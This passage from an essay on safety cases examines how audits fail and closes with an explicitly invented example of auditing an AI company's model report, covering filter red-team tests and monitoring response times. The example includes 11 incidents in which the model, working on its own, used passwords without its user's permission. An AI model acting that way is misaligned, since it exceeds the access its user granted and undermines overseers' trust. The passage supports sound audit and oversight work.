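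Their advice on reuse carries a similar risk. They recommend argument templates that experts have analysed in advance, built from five standard kinds of step. These are closer to argument patterns than to the nearly complete documents called templates here. Each step has a place for the extra conditions that make it valid, which should prevent many common errors of reasoning, but a bad premise entered there could also look more credible than it is.

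A reviewer can get some idea of whether the doubts were real by asking who raised them, what changed as a result and which are still open. Twelve defeaters that the author raised and closed on the same afternoon deserve much less credit than three from a maintenance crew, if one of the three led to a redesign and another is still unanswered. The organiser of a planted-flaw trial can also test a countercase team by giving it a safety case with a serious error and checking whether the team's argument mentions the error.

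SCSC has modest hopes for all such measures. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people can at best learn to recognise situations where they are likely to go wrong, and try harder when the stakes are high. It recommends that engineers ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?" It also notes that cognitive biases are unintentional. Better questions about doubt will not stop a manager who knowingly hides open hazards, as one did at BAE.

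### Audits that reassure

Safety audits are an older attempt to solve the same problem, and their record is a warning to anyone who hopes to solve it with more checks. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure, in four groups:

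- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- They left people confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- They neglected critical hazards and concentrated on paperwork.

The last group includes audits that were "failing silently", meaning that the auditors missed a threat while praising the organisation. This is an especially harmful form of probative blindness because the praise gives managers a reason to stop worrying.

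The study shows how audits fail, but not how often. Accident reports leave out cases where an audit prevented an accident, and investigators who know what happened can easily see what an auditor should have noticed. Rae also helped develop the idea of probative blindness, so the two papers do not support it independently.

Hutchinson's work on what auditors ask for is less prone to hindsight bias. He discussed it on the podcast The Safety of Work, whose notes describe an examination of 327 corrective actions and a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. The paper's title, which begins "Audit masquerade", contrasts comfort with treatment. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits make work safer.

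One simple way to examine the review of a safety case is to sort the comments by whether the reviewer wanted a change to the document, or to the system or its use. If the reviewer asked for clearer wording in 40 comments and never asked for a different alarm, the review probably improved only the document. Whoever sorts the comments has to read them, because some changes to the document do matter, such as correcting a dangerous instruction.

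### The tests applied to an AI model report

Imagine a company that releases its fifth AI model in a year. In a 40-page report, the company concludes that the model can help with serious cyberattacks, but that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The company filters dangerous requests, and staff suspend any account that sets off an alarm. An outside auditor has the reports for all five models and access to the company's records. The details that follow are invented.

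The auditor starts with the main evidence, that all 200 of the testers' attempts to get past the filter failed. To check whether a bad filter would have done worse, the auditor repeats the attempts against last year's filter, which the company still has. Users defeated that filter within a week of its release, yet 196 of the 200 attempts fail. The original result is almost as likely with a bad filter as with a good one, so it is very weak evidence that the new filter works. Aircraft engineers can rarely repeat a test on a system they know to be unsafe, but an AI company often can with little effort.

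Comparing the reports shows that most of the chapter on monitoring is the same as last time. Much of the repetition is harmless, since the company still uses the same software. But all five reports state that staff respond to alarms within 15 minutes, although the number of users has tripled. The company's records for the past month show a typical response time of 50 minutes. Three of the five people on the night shift did not know they were allowed to suspend an account without a manager's approval.

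The report lists three changes to the model as results of the company's safety tests, but according to the engineering records, two of them began before the tests. The third did result from a test. After a bad result, the company delayed the release by nine days to retrain the filter. This counts in the company's favour and shows that at least some of the testing could affect a decision.

All five reports consider the same four hazards. The company's incident records include 11 cases in which the model, working on its own, used passwords without its user's permission, but no report lists this as a hazard. The auditor also reads the section on what could undermine the conclusion. It lists six possibilities, including unauthorised action by the model, and marks each one "not observed". Whoever wrote it had apparently not seen the incident records.

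Finally, the auditor plants ten errors in a draft of the next report, five in new passages and five in passages carried over. The company's reviewers find four of the errors in the new passages and none in the old ones. If reviewers were as likely to catch errors in old passages as in new ones, and the errors were equally hard to find, a split this uneven would happen only about 5% of the time. This result is reason enough for the company to have somebody reread the old passages, though it doesn't settle whether familiar text makes reviewers inattentive.

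These findings show that the report gives little reason to believe the safeguards work, though they don't prove that the model is dangerous. The auditor should ask for a filter test hard enough that last year's version fails it, and for enough night staff to meet the 15-minute limit. The auditor should also ask the company to investigate the 11 incidents before it releases a sixth model. Someone with only the published reports could have noticed the repeated 15-minute figure and the unchanged list of dangers, but could not have learned about the night shift or the passwords.
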